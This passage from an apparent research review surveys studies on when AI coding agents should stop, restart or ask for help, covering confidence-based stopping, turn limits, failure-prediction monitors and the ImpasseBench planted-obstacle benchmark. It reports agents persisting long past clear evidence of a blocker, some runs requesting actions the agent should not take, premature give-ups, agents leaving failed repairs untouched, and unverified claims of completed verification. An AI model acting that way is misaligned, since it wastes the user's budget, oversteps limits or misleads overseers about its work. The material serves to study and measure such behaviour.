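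A model's confidence may be more useful when the model can compare its work with a similar case. In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a summary of an earlier successful repair and asked for a confidence score after each edit or test. The harness stopped the agent when the score was high enough. In mini-SWE-agent, this cut the cost by about 19% with each of two models, and the resolution rate rose by 0.6 and 1.0 points. These were separate runs, not replays, so chance could hide a small loss. In another harness, the resolution rate fell by about 10 points when the agent still stopped on confidence but had no earlier cases.

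### Training the agent to stop

Yang and colleagues also built the twice-passed rule into the agent by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). They cut the agent's recorded runs at the point where the rule fired and trained the model to submit there. To keep its behavior otherwise unchanged, they also trained it on earlier points in the runs, with the agent's actual next action as the correct response. The training set had 215 examples of stopping and 896 of continuing.

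Six repeats of the training with different random seeds cut the cost by 30.0% on average, and by at least 28% each time, on 256 tasks outside the training set. The resolution rate fell by an average of 1.2 points, with individual results ranging from a 3.1-point loss to a 1.2-point gain. As with the external rule, the savings are well supported, but the effect on quality remains uncertain. In SWE-agent, the trained agent cut the cost by 56.9% and the resolution rate by 3.2 points, about the same trade-off as the rule it had learned.

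Training on the same runs without the stopping examples saved nothing, and the position of the examples was crucial. When the researchers placed them at random points, the agent learned to give up and resolved only 2.2% of tasks. Placing them at typical stopping times, but not directly after a passing test, made the agent score 14.6 points lower than training on the rule did, under the original scoring.

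Even the properly trained agents submitted without any passing test more often than the original agent did. They had partly learned to stop earlier in general, not just when the evidence justified it. A developer who trains an agent this way would still need a completion gate to catch these submissions.

### Fixed turn limits

A turn limit is simpler because it doesn't depend on test results. Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, ran three commercial models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks without a limit, then set limits based on how many turns each model had used. A limit at the 75th percentile, for example, is long enough for three quarters of the model's original runs. They also reminded the agent after each command how many turns it had left.

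| Model | Solved with no limit | Solved with limit at 75th percentile | Solved with limit at 25th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 71% (cost −24%) | 60% (cost −47%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 65% (cost −68%) | 26% (cost −87%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 57% (cost −38%) | 49% (cost −63%) |

Gao and Peng suggest that moderate pressure made Gemini more focused. But Gemini's gain was only two tasks out of 100, which could easily be chance.

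A limit lowers the score much more if the harness discards unfinished work. Yang and colleagues applied the 75th-percentile limit to their replayed runs of Qwen3.6-27B. When they counted every run that reached the limit as a failure, the limit saved 13% to 21% of the cost and lowered the score by 8 to 16 points. Submitting the current patch at the limit saved the same amount and lowered the score by at most 4.3 points. On those runs, the twice-passed rule saved 18% to 23% and lowered the score by less than 3 points. All of these figures use the original scoring.

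Gao and Peng also tested a flexible limit, in which an agent that runs out of turns gets one extension. Starting at the 25th percentile and extending to the 50th cost 6% to 24% less than a fixed limit at the 50th, with equal or slightly better results. However, the three models scored an average of 8 points lower than they did with no limit. When Guo and colleagues tested this strategy as a comparison for *EET*, they found a similar loss of 10.7 points and savings of 41.4%.

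It's less clear whether telling the agent about its limit helps. With the tightest limit, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 60% of tasks with reminders, against an estimated 24% without them. Gao and Peng estimated the 24% from runs with no limit, counting every success that exceeded the limit as a failure, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reminders from the effect of how the harness treats unfinished work.

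*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on 136 small repair tasks with the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B. A token limit that allowed about two attempts lowered the resolution rate from 73.5% to 53.5%. Telling the agent about the limit raised the rate to 57.9%, but an irrelevant sentence of similar length raised it to 60.7%, so there was no sign that the information itself helped. Each reply in this experiment was a complete program that the harness tested immediately. An agent that edits a large project over many turns can use a warning to finish and submit its patch in time, which may be why reminders appeared more useful in Gao and Peng's study.

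## Replayed runs: whether failure can be predicted early

Yang and colleagues' replays suggest that a harness could save a large share of the cost by abandoning hopeless runs, if a monitor could reliably predict failure early. Several published monitors seem able to do this. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often report an AUC between 0.85 and 0.94 for recent monitors. The AUC is the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

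But a monitor can reach a high AUC by recognising hard tasks, even if it can't tell which attempts at a given task will fail.

### Pooled and within-task AUC

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two Django tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a monitor uses each task's failure rate as the risk score for every attempt, 10% for the easy task and 90% for the hard one, regardless of what happens in the run. Pairing each of the 10 successful runs with each of the 10 failed ones gives 100 comparisons.

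| Successful run | Failed run | Pairs | Ranking | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy task | Hard task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong | 0 |

The pooled AUC, which uses all the pairs, is 90/100, or 0.90. The within-task AUC uses only the 18 pairs in which both runs attempted the same task. All 18 are ties, so this AUC is 0.50.

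The two measures are related by

pooled AUC = *w* × within-task AUC + (1 − *w*) × cross-task AUC

where *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task. In the example *w* is 18%, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In a collection of 67,074 runs on 6,306 tasks, it is 0.0034%. If a monitor's within-task ranking improved from random to perfect and its other comparisons stayed the same, its pooled AUC would rise by less than 0.00002.

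Pooled AUC is still useful for deciding which tasks to attempt or which model to use. Deciding whether to restart is different because the new run faces the same task. In the alarm formula that Jain and Vedam analyzed, a hard task lowers the chance of success for both the current run and its replacement, so difficulty alone is not a reason to restart.

### What the first 20,000 tokens reveal

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of early prediction, covering 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and harness. The main one was Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands, with 67,074 runs. The others were Qwen3.5-122B in OpenHands and in SWE-agent, and MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands. Repeated attempts at the same task usually had the same outcome, which makes task difficulty a strong predictor.

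The main decision point was 20,000 tokens into the transcript, when nearly all runs were still active. In the main setting, 88% of the active runs had already run a test and 33% had edited code. Srinivasan and colleagues tried four kinds of predictor and tested each on projects that it hadn't seen in training:

- **Action counts:** A simple statistical model combined features of the issue text with counts from the run, such as files read, repeated commands, errors and edits.
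- **Text embeddings:** A language model converted the issue, the agent's first reply and the first tool output into lists of numbers, which a second model used to predict the outcome.
- **Same-task training:** A model learned only from differences in action counts between successful and failed attempts at the same task.
- **A small language model:** Qwen3-0.6B, adapted from the monitor in FailFast-RestartSmart, read the issue and the latest messages. Each training step used one successful and one failed attempt at the same task.

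For comparison, they also built an oracle that used only how often the agent had solved each task in other attempts. The table gives the results for the main setting.

| Predictor | Tokens into the run | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action counts | 5,000 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Action counts | 20,000 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Text embeddings | 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Same-task training | 20,000 | – | 0.50 |
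| Small language model | 20,000 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.50 |
| Oracle (task solve rate) | 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The oracle gives every attempt at a task the same score, so its within-task AUC has to be 0.50. Adding the action counts to the oracle changed neither figure.

These null results aren't due to a small sample. The 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.51 for the same-task model, based on 38,447 pairs, and from 0.48 to 0.51 for the small language model. Results were also close to chance on easy, medium and hard tasks.

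However, the language model's result is weaker evidence than its narrow interval suggests, because the model's input was limited to 4,096 tokens and its probability estimates were worse than a constant guess of 50% in all three test groups. A better-trained or larger monitor might detect a signal that this one missed.

In the main setting, the action counts gave some signal later in the run. Their within-task AUC rose to 0.52 at 30,000 tokens, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000, but only 23% of the runs lasted beyond 60,000 tokens. In the other three settings, their AUC was still indistinguishable from chance at 40,000 tokens. Even at the end of a run, the share of the correct patch's locations that the agent had edited reached an AUC of only 0.62. A live monitor couldn't use that measure, because it requires the correct patch.

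### Later signals and weaker agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that within-task prediction was near chance on the Qwen3-Coder runs, from 2 to 20 turns in. The two studies share those runs and one author, so this isn't independent confirmation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also examined other agents, and some of those agents' failures were easier to predict.

On about 80,000 SWE-agent runs with three Llama-3 models, the within-task AUC was 0.52 after 2 turns, 0.60 after 10 and 0.65 after 20. Of these runs, 83% failed. The AUC also rose, from 0.51 to 0.60, among runs that all lasted at least 10 turns, so the loss of short runs doesn't fully explain the increase. After 10 turns, the AUC was 0.64 for the smallest Llama model and 0.57 for the largest.

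A third collection covered 17 models and included non-coding tasks. Within-task AUC was 0.83 for the weakest model but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than capability, so this doesn't prove that greater capability makes failures harder to predict. Still, a monitor tested on a weak agent may not work on a stronger one.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also checked whether the agent model's internal activations contain information that the transcript doesn't. Predictors trained on these activations had a within-task AUC of 0.51 for each of two models, averaged across several points in the first ten turns. For one of the models, the sample was large enough to rule out an AUC of about 0.55 or higher.

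Some published monitors also look better than they are because their tests use information that isn't available during a run. For example, placing a checkpoint 25% of the way through a run requires knowing its final length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a monitor called Automata and found an AUC of 0.63 at that checkpoint, compared with 0.57 at a fixed turn where it had seen about as much of the run. The final length alone gave an AUC of 0.61.

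### Restarts under a shared token limit

A weak predictor could still be useful if restarts were cheap and usually worked. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded attempts. When a rule stops a run after *b* = 20,000 tokens, another recorded attempt at the same task takes its place. The result is an average over all available replacements. Both attempts share a limit of *B* tokens, so a replacement of length *L* counts as a success only if it solves the task and *L* ≤ *B* − *b*. The total cost is

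*K* = *b* + min(*L*, *B* − *b*)

With a limit of 75,000 tokens, a replacement that needs 50,000 to succeed counts as a success because it brings the total to 70,000. One that needs 60,000 would bring the total to 80,000, so it runs out of budget and counts as a failure.

The learned rule scored runs with the action-count model and restarted those below a threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues compared it with restarting the same share of runs at random and with letting every run continue. These are the success rates when the rule restarted the lower-scoring half of the active runs under the 75,000-token limit.

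| Setting | Continue | Learned restart | Random restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder, OpenHands | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5, SWE-agent | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.5, OpenHands | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

The learned rule beat random restarts in both Qwen3.5 settings, although it could barely distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. An invented example shows how this can happen. An agent makes ten attempts at an easy task and ten at a hard one:

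- On the easy task, a run succeeds 80% of the time if it continues and 50% if the harness restarts it, because less budget remains.
- On the hard task, the rates are 10% and 5%.

Letting all 20 runs continue gives 9 successes on average. Restarting five randomly chosen runs of each task gives 7.25. A rule that restarts all ten runs of the hard task gives 8.5, which is better than random restarts but worse than no restarts.

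Srinivasan and colleagues separate this effect from real detection of failing runs with an exact formula. The difference in success rate between learned and random restarts is

Σₜ (*nₜ*/*N*) *D̄ₜv̄ₜ* + (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*Dᵢ* − *D̄ₜ*)(*vᵢ* − *v̄ₜ*)

- *N* is the number of starting runs, and *nₜ* is how many attempts at task *t* are still active at the decision point. The second sum covers all active runs, with *t* as the task of run *i*.
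- *Dᵢ* is how much more often the learned rule stops run *i* than the random rule does.
- *vᵢ* is the value of restarting run *i*, meaning the replacement's chance of success minus 1 if the original would have succeeded within the limit, or minus 0 if not.
- *D̄ₜ* and *v̄ₜ* are the averages for the active attempts at task *t*.

The first term measures the effect of stopping some tasks more often than others, and the second measures the effect of choosing among attempts at the same task. In the invented example, the first term is 0.0625, the full advantage of 1.25 successes in 20 runs, and the second is zero. In the real SWE-agent setting, the first term accounted for 1.75 of the 1.98 points by which the learned rule beat random restarts. Across the four settings, choosing among attempts at the same task changed the success rate by only −0.11 to +0.24 points.

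Focusing restarts on hard tasks stops fewer runs that would have succeeded, but the replacements also succeed less often. In the Qwen3-Coder and MiniMax settings, the second effect was larger, so the learned rule did worse than random restarts.

Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the comparison with four token limits and seven thresholds for each combination of setting and restart rule, or 224 configurations in total. In 216, letting runs continue was better on either success rate or average token use and no worse on the other. Seven were exact ties. In the remaining one, restarts raised the success rate by 0.003 percentage points but used 376 more tokens per run.

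The evidence is weaker than a count of 216 configurations makes it seem, because the configurations reuse the same runs and half of them have limits of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens. Restarts had almost no chance at those limits, since 91% to 100% of runs needed more tokens than a replacement would have had left. The limits of 75,000 and 100,000 tokens are a fairer test, and there continuing did better than restarting in 111 of 112 configurations. A replacement has less budget and has to explore the project again. In the SWE-agent setting, restarting half the active runs therefore solved fewer tasks than continuing and used slightly more tokens on average (69,900 compared with 68,100).

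Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how accurate a monitor would have to be for stopping runs early to help. In their replay, an agent had a fixed token budget for 250 tasks and could use any tokens it saved for more attempts at unsolved tasks. They added simulated monitors of varying accuracy to a rule that already used task difficulty to choose what to attempt. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the monitor helped only if its within-task AUC after five turns reached about 0.84. With 5 million, it had to reach about 0.93. Real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 at that stage. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did with 25 million.

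### Restarts that keep the earlier edits

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that restarts raised an agent's resolution rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the restarted runs kept the abandoned run's edits and got a fresh budget.

The monitor is a 0.6-billion-parameter model that reads the issue, the last eight steps and the latest step that changed the patch. It was trained on the final outcomes of runs, the share of hidden FAIL_TO_PASS tests that the code passed at each stage, and pairs of successful and failed runs on the same task. Runs last at most 100 steps, and the monitor raises no alarm in the first 20.

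Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent five times on each of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They first tested using the monitor to stop runs without restarting them, with a threshold that allowed false alarms on at most 5% of successful runs. According to the published rates, the monitor stopped 67 runs, 51 of which would have failed. This saved 20.4% of the tokens, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps. The other 16 runs would have succeeded, so stopping them lowers the resolution rate by 3.2 percentage points. With the same model and harness, the twice-passed rule saved about as much and lost fewer successes, though on a different selection of tasks.

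To test restarts, Wang and colleagues let the monitor raise false alarms on up to 25% of successful runs. It stopped 194 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. They compared a cold restart, which begins again from the original code, with a restart that offers the new agent the old edits. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Cold restart | Restart with old edits |
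| --- | --- | --- |
| Failing runs rescued (of 114) | 23 | 33 |
| Successful runs lost (of 80) | 22 | 7 |
| Net change in successes | +1 | +26 |
| Resolution rate | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

The cold restart barely helped, even with a fresh budget. This agrees with the replays by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which cold restarts under a shared limit did worse than continuing. Task difficulty also influenced the results, since fresh runs succeeded in 73% of the cases where the abandoned run would have succeeded, but in only 20% of those where it would have failed.

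To carry over the edits, the harness lets the flagged run continue until it has made another edit and then gone five steps without one. A new agent starts with the original code and none of the old conversation. It gets a command that can show, apply or remove the earlier changes, and a warning that they may be incomplete or wrong. The restarts lost 7 of the 80 successful runs with this delay, and about 15 when the harness saved the edits immediately after an alarm.

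Keeping the edits works better than a cold restart mostly because it loses fewer successful runs. False alarms may do less harm because the edits preserve some of the run's progress. Agents often write a correct patch early, so some abandoned runs may already have contained one.

Restarts that kept the old edits also helped two other models, by 3.0 to 4.0 points. For each model on its own, the advantage over a cold restart could be due to chance. All of these restarts used more tokens than the ordinary runs, so the results don't show whether restarting with the edits would beat continuing the run if both had the same token limit.

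It's also unclear how much the monitor contributed. Wang and colleagues don't report its within-task AUC. When they removed the recent steps from its input, the share of failing runs it caught fell from 58% to 45% at a false-alarm limit of 15%, so the monitor uses more than the issue text. But recent steps can also show that a task is hard. The comparison with cold restarts uses the same alarms for both methods, so it measures the value of keeping the edits, not of the alarms.

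### Decisions that need only task difficulty

Choosing which tasks to work on requires comparing tasks, not attempts at the same task. In another replay by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, an agent could use 2 million tokens on 500 SWE-bench tasks. Giving each task a turn solved 53. Choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success per token solved 162, and exact success rates would have raised that to 173. The estimates started from another model's results on the same tasks, and the rule for choosing tasks also relied on knowing each task's average token use in advance, so a developer with new tasks should expect a smaller gain.

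EET, Guo and colleagues' system for ending runs based on confidence scores, can also give up on a task without restarting. It can do this in harnesses such as Trae Agent, which normally writes three patches for each task and then selects one. After each patch, the model gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. The harness stops generating patches if the score is above 90, because the patch is probably good enough, or below 40, because the task looks too hard.

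Patches with confidence scores above 90 passed the hidden tests 64% to 93% of the time, depending on the harness and model, while those with scores below 40 passed 9% to 14% of the time. These rates combine different tasks, so a low score may mainly indicate a hard task. That is still useful for deciding whether to write another patch, since the next patch has to solve the same task. The score also comes after a complete attempt, when the model has much more evidence than a monitor does at 20,000 tokens.

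In Trae Agent, EET cut the cost by 28% with GPT-5-mini and left the resolution rate at 66.2%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it cut the cost by 37% and lowered the rate by 0.2 points. Probably less than half of those savings came from giving up on hard tasks. The average number of patches fell from 3 to 2.1 on solved tasks and to 2.3 or 2.5 on unsolved ones, so roughly 70% to 80% of the avoided patches were for tasks the agent solved.

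## Controlled experiments with planted obstacles

An experimenter who plants an obstacle knows what blocks the agent, what the agent would have to see to recognize it, and whether further work could help. In the replayed runs, nobody could say for certain whether or when a failing run had become hopeless. *Knowing When to Stop* plants obstacles in ImpasseBench, a benchmark that breaks the environment of otherwise solvable repair tasks.

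### Twelve ways to block a repair

The researchers took 102 tasks from SWE-smith, a large collection of repair tasks built from real Python projects. They planted twelve kinds of fault in four categories. Several involve the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run.

| Category | Planted faults | Right response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Persistent barrier** | Read-only file system; no space to write; unreadable source code; source code the agent can't change; missing software package; sandbox lost early | Check for a permitted way around it, then ask for help |
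| **Limit on testing** | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; sandbox lost after an edit | Save the repair and report that it is untested |
| **Temporary fault** | Git command that fails once; sandbox that fails twice | Try again and continue |
| **Nothing to fix** | The reported bug is already gone | Report this and change nothing |

The expired database password in the fourth rate-limiting run would be a persistent barrier. An agent will fail the tasks with temporary faults if it asks for help at every error, and most of the tasks with persistent barriers if it never asks.

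The agent could run shell commands, edit files and declare the task complete. When it did so, it could mark the repair as unverified and explain why, so even in the basic version it could end a blocked run honestly. The budget was 80 steps, which was enough for 98.5% of the runs with no fault or a temporary one.

Eight models attempted the tasks with every applicable fault and without any, once with the basic tools and once with an added tool for asking a human for help. This produced 19,371 runs. Two of the faults applied to only 33 and 56 of the tasks.

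### Marking when the agent has seen enough

A fixed step limit can't identify over-persistence because agents run into the fault at different times. The researchers therefore wrote a card for each fault that lists the evidence an agent needs, and a program compares the card with the agent's commands and their output. For a persistent barrier, the evidence is sufficient at the first step by which the run contains all of the following:

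1. The expected error, repeated without interruption as often as the card requires. One error is enough for a read-only file system, but a lost sandbox requires three in a row.
2. An observation that shows the cause, which may be the error message itself.
3. For a missing package only, a failed attempt to install or download it.

The benchmark counts a premature handoff if the agent stops before this point. An agent that keeps working long afterwards is over-persisting, but the point isn't a strict deadline because the agent may reasonably make a few more checks.

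Timing also matters in other experiments with planted errors. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined 44 runs in which customer-service agents relied on a planted falsehood and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the falsehood in only 17 of those runs.

In one ImpasseBench run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to repair sqlparse, a library that analyzes database queries. The source folder was read-only and belonged to root, the administrator account. A denied edit alone isn't enough to show that the agent is blocked, because it might be able to change the permissions itself. The agent also has to see that root owns the folder, or try to change the permissions and be refused.

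According to the detailed record, the agent first met the fault at step 12 and had enough evidence at step 13, though the paper's opening illustration of the run places the evidence at step 5. Asking for help would have been premature at step 12 and timely at step 14. Instead, the agent made 67 more tool calls and ran out of budget at step 80. In the matching run with the help tool, it had the evidence at step 12 but made 30 more calls before it asked for help at step 43.

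The evidence point is clearest when the error message includes the cause. For a lost sandbox, the researchers set it by convention. They treat the loss as permanent after a third failure, because the temporary fault produces the same connection error twice and then clears. An agent doesn't know this rule, and in practice a connection might recover on the fourth attempt. Jain and Vedam described this problem, in which two situations that call for different decisions produce the same record.

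### Enough evidence, but no stop

Agents rarely failed to find the evidence. Without the help tool, 98.6% of runs with a persistent barrier reached the evidence point. The following figures come from the 4,271 pairs of runs that reached it both with and without the tool:

- The agents had sufficient evidence after 7.5 steps on average.
- They then made a mean of 38.9 further tool calls, which used 54.5% of the remaining budget.
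- Only 20.3% ended their run within ten steps of the evidence point.
- 34.0% continued until the budget was gone.

Only some of the extra calls were loops. When the sandbox was lost early, 79% of Kimi K2.5's calls past the evidence point exactly repeated an earlier one from the same period, compared with 6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models made more than 70 calls per run past that point. A loop detector would probably catch Kimi quickly, but it would have far fewer repeated calls to detect with Haiku.

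### Adding a way to ask for help

The help tool ends the run and files a report that describes the obstacle, the evidence, what the agent tried, what help it needs and when work can resume. With this tool, the mean number of calls after the evidence point fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The evidence point stayed at 7.5 steps, so the improvement came from agents acting sooner on what they had learned.

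The effect varied widely between models. The table covers runs with persistent barriers. Its figures for runs with the tool are calculated from the published baselines and changes.

| Model | Calls after evidence: without → with tool | Budget exhausted: without → with tool | Runs that asked for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10 → 2 | 0% → 0% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 → 4 | 0% → 0% | 90.8% |
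| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 → 14 | 40.5% → 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60 → 29 | 48.8% → 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68 → 23 | 87.1% → 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 → 36 | 90.4% → 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 22 → 18 | 0.6% → 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 15 → 14 | 0.6% → 0% | 19.7% |

The tool made the biggest difference to models that otherwise kept going until they reached the budget limit. The Qwen models rarely reached it, because they usually declared the task complete and marked the repair as unverified. A low rate of budget exhaustion therefore doesn't show that a model asks for help when it should.

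About 3.9% of the runs without the tool also contained requests for actions the agent shouldn't have taken, always after the evidence point, compared with 0.7% of the runs with the tool.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of its instruction, which told agents to use the tool for persistent infrastructure problems they couldn't fix themselves. That wording closely describes most of the planted barriers, so a vaguer instruction might work less well. The benefit was also small for some faults that called for a different response. The share of runs that ended correctly rose only from 12.1% to 14.8% when the tests were unreadable, and from 10.7% to 11.5% when the bug was already gone. The second change could easily be chance.

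An easy way to stop can also make agents give up too soon. With the sandbox fault that clears after two failed calls, agents asked for help and left an empty patch in 10 of the 816 runs with the tool. All ten runs failed the hidden tests. Nine were by GPT-5.6 Terra and one was by Kimi, and in all ten the fault first appeared in the file editor. Terra gave up in 9 of the 15 runs where the editor failed first, but in none of the 87 where a shell command did. The two models kept going in 14 other runs where the editor failed first. All 14 produced a patch, and 8 passed.

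These ten runs had little effect on the average. Across all models, the success rate was 60.0% without the tool and 59.1% with it on tasks with this fault, and 60.8% and 61.3% on tasks without a fault. For Terra alone, success on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant.

### A monitor that points out the evidence

Qwen3-Coder 30B, which had the lowest success rate on unblocked tasks, mostly ignored the help tool. The researchers therefore built a progress monitor into the harness. It looks for fixed patterns in the commands and their output, without being told which fault is present:

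- **Permission problem:** the system denies access to a file, the output shows who owns it, and an attempt to change its permissions fails. All three observations must concern the same path.
- **Read-only or full file system:** two attempts to write to the same path fail with a matching error.

When a pattern is complete, the harness follows the tool's output with a reminder that lists the observations and prompts the agent to consider what diagnosis, permitted recovery or useful work remains. The reminder also includes a draft help request with the errors and attempted commands filled in. The agent can still continue, ask for help or finish. The monitor records connection errors but sends no reminder for them, because they don't show whether an outage is permanent.

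The test used 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that had not been used to develop the monitor. Qwen had the help tool both with and without the reminders. If it asked for help, a script removed the obstacle, and Qwen continued with its saved patch, its conversation and the rest of its 80 steps. Across five persistent obstacles, the reminders raised the share of runs that asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share that ended with a successful repair from 7.6% to 21.8%.

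| Fault (102 runs per version) | Asked for help: without → with reminders | Repaired: without → with reminders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code the agent can't change | 4 → 79 | 2 → 43 |
| Unreadable source code | 12 → 51 | 4 → 26 |
| Read-only file system | 2 → 14 | 0 → 7 |
| No space to write | 3 → 14 | 1 → 9 |
| Sandbox lost early | 62 → 59 | 32 → 26 |
| **Total** | **83 → 217** | **39 → 111** |

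The two permission faults accounted for 63 of the 72 additional repairs. There was no gain for the lost sandbox, as one would expect, since there were no reminders for connection errors.

None of these runs succeeded before the script removed the obstacle, which confirms that the obstacles prevented a repair. Afterward, about half of the runs succeeded (111 of 217), which is close to Qwen's success rate on tasks without a fault. The reminders therefore helped mainly by getting more agents to ask. Each additional repair took nearly two additional interventions, which a person would have to carry out in practice.

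The results were different for a missing package, which the researchers analyzed separately. Qwen never asked for help with it but still repaired the code in 46 of 100 runs without the reminders and 48 with them, apparently because it could write a correct patch without the package. Continuing past the evidence point was often the right choice, so it's doubtful whether these runs should count as over-persistence. This fault accounts for only about 6% of the runs with persistent barriers in the main experiment, so it has little effect on the averages.

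On 149 tasks without a fault, Qwen solved 75 without the monitor's messages and 73 with them (50.3% and 49.0%). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the monitor as harmless only if the estimated change wasn't negative and they could rule out a loss of 3 points or more. The monitor met neither condition, because the estimated change was a loss of 1.3 points and a loss of up to about 11 points was consistent with the data. But the monitor sent no reminders on these tasks, so the small difference probably came from random variation between runs. With no false alarms in 149 runs, the true false-alarm rate on similar tasks is probably below about 2%.

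This result shows that reminders can get a model that rarely asks for help to do so, at least when the error messages fit a known pattern. It doesn't show whether the monitor would stop a model like Haiku that keeps going, because Qwen almost never exhausted its budget in this test, even without reminders.

### What the handoff reports left out

A request for help is useful only if the person who receives it can act on it. In the main experiment, agents filed 3,150 reports on persistent barriers. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 of them without being shown which model had written each one. It rated 74.1% sufficient for someone to start work and the other 25.9% partly sufficient.

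Almost every report fully described the obstacle (99.7%), the help needed (100.0%) and the condition for resuming work (99.6%). However, 35.7% did not fully describe the agent's progress: what it had finished, what remained and what it had tested. This gap appeared in 793 of the 815 reports rated partly sufficient. A developer taking over such a task would know, for example, that the folder needs write access, but not whether a half-finished repair exists. A form with separate fields for completed work, remaining work and test results might help.

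Models that often asked for help didn't always write sufficient reports. Kimi K2.5 asked for help in 82.0% of its runs, but only 52.7% of its reports were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B asked in 19.7% of its runs, and 86.9% of its reports were sufficient. Across all eight models, 54% of the runs with a persistent barrier ended with a sufficient report.

Nobody has checked these ratings against human judgement, and the judge was one of the models under review. Its own reports received the highest score, 92.1%. The ratings also measure whether the information is present, not whether it is true. The researchers tried a second check, this one for accuracy, but left it out of the results because it made mistakes, such as treating a command that had worked before the sandbox failed as proof that the sandbox was still available.

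### Why ordinary premature stops are harder to detect

The monitor sent no reminder on any of the 149 tasks without a fault, although Qwen failed 76 of them. The researchers designed it to detect only evidence of a blocked environment. The first rate-limiting run, which stopped with two requirements unmet, would produce no such evidence. Monitors that steer ordinary repair runs need other signals.

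ImpasseBench also provides little evidence about false claims of completion. In the runs where the researchers considered this question, agents claimed 5,674 times that they had verified their work. The researchers resolved only 54 of these claims, far too few to estimate how often such claims are false. The record supported 37 and contradicted 17.

The planted barriers usually produce an error early, while someone can still remove them, but ordinary mistakes may show up much later. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and passed the point of no recovery by about step 12, but in half, no sign of the error appeared until about step 16. Most of the errors came from how the agent handled information, not from the environment.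 Human annotators identified these points in hindsight, and "no recovery" means that the agent didn't recover, even if it could have. The runs used models from 2025.

An obstacle may also produce no error, so an agent can miss it even when it has a way to ask for help. If the rate-limiting request had left out the number of requests per minute, the agent could have just picked one. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps, ambiguities or contradictions in each task and gave agents a tool for asking about them. On software tasks, four models asked about only 23.5% to 36.2% of the planted problems. They solved 1.3% to 9.4% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 67% to 85% when they had all the information from the start.

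Among experiments with planted obstacles, *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents stop too early. It gave agents 150 reported bugs in code that already contained a failed repair by a weaker model. The agents should have noticed that the bug was still there and fixed it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the program code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Sonnet solved 8.7% of the tasks, compared with 27.3% when the same tasks came without the failed repair, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 5.3%, compared with 24.4%.

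Gloaguen and colleagues also tried telling the agents to reproduce the bug first and, if it was gone, to report that and change nothing. On 200 tasks where the bug really was fixed, Sonnet correctly left the code alone in 80.5% of cases with this instruction, up from 65.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 88.5%, up from 60.5%. On the failed repairs, the same instruction made the agents perform worse. Sonnet left the defective code unchanged in 81.3% of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in 93.6%.

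## Controlled experiments in which a monitor intervenes

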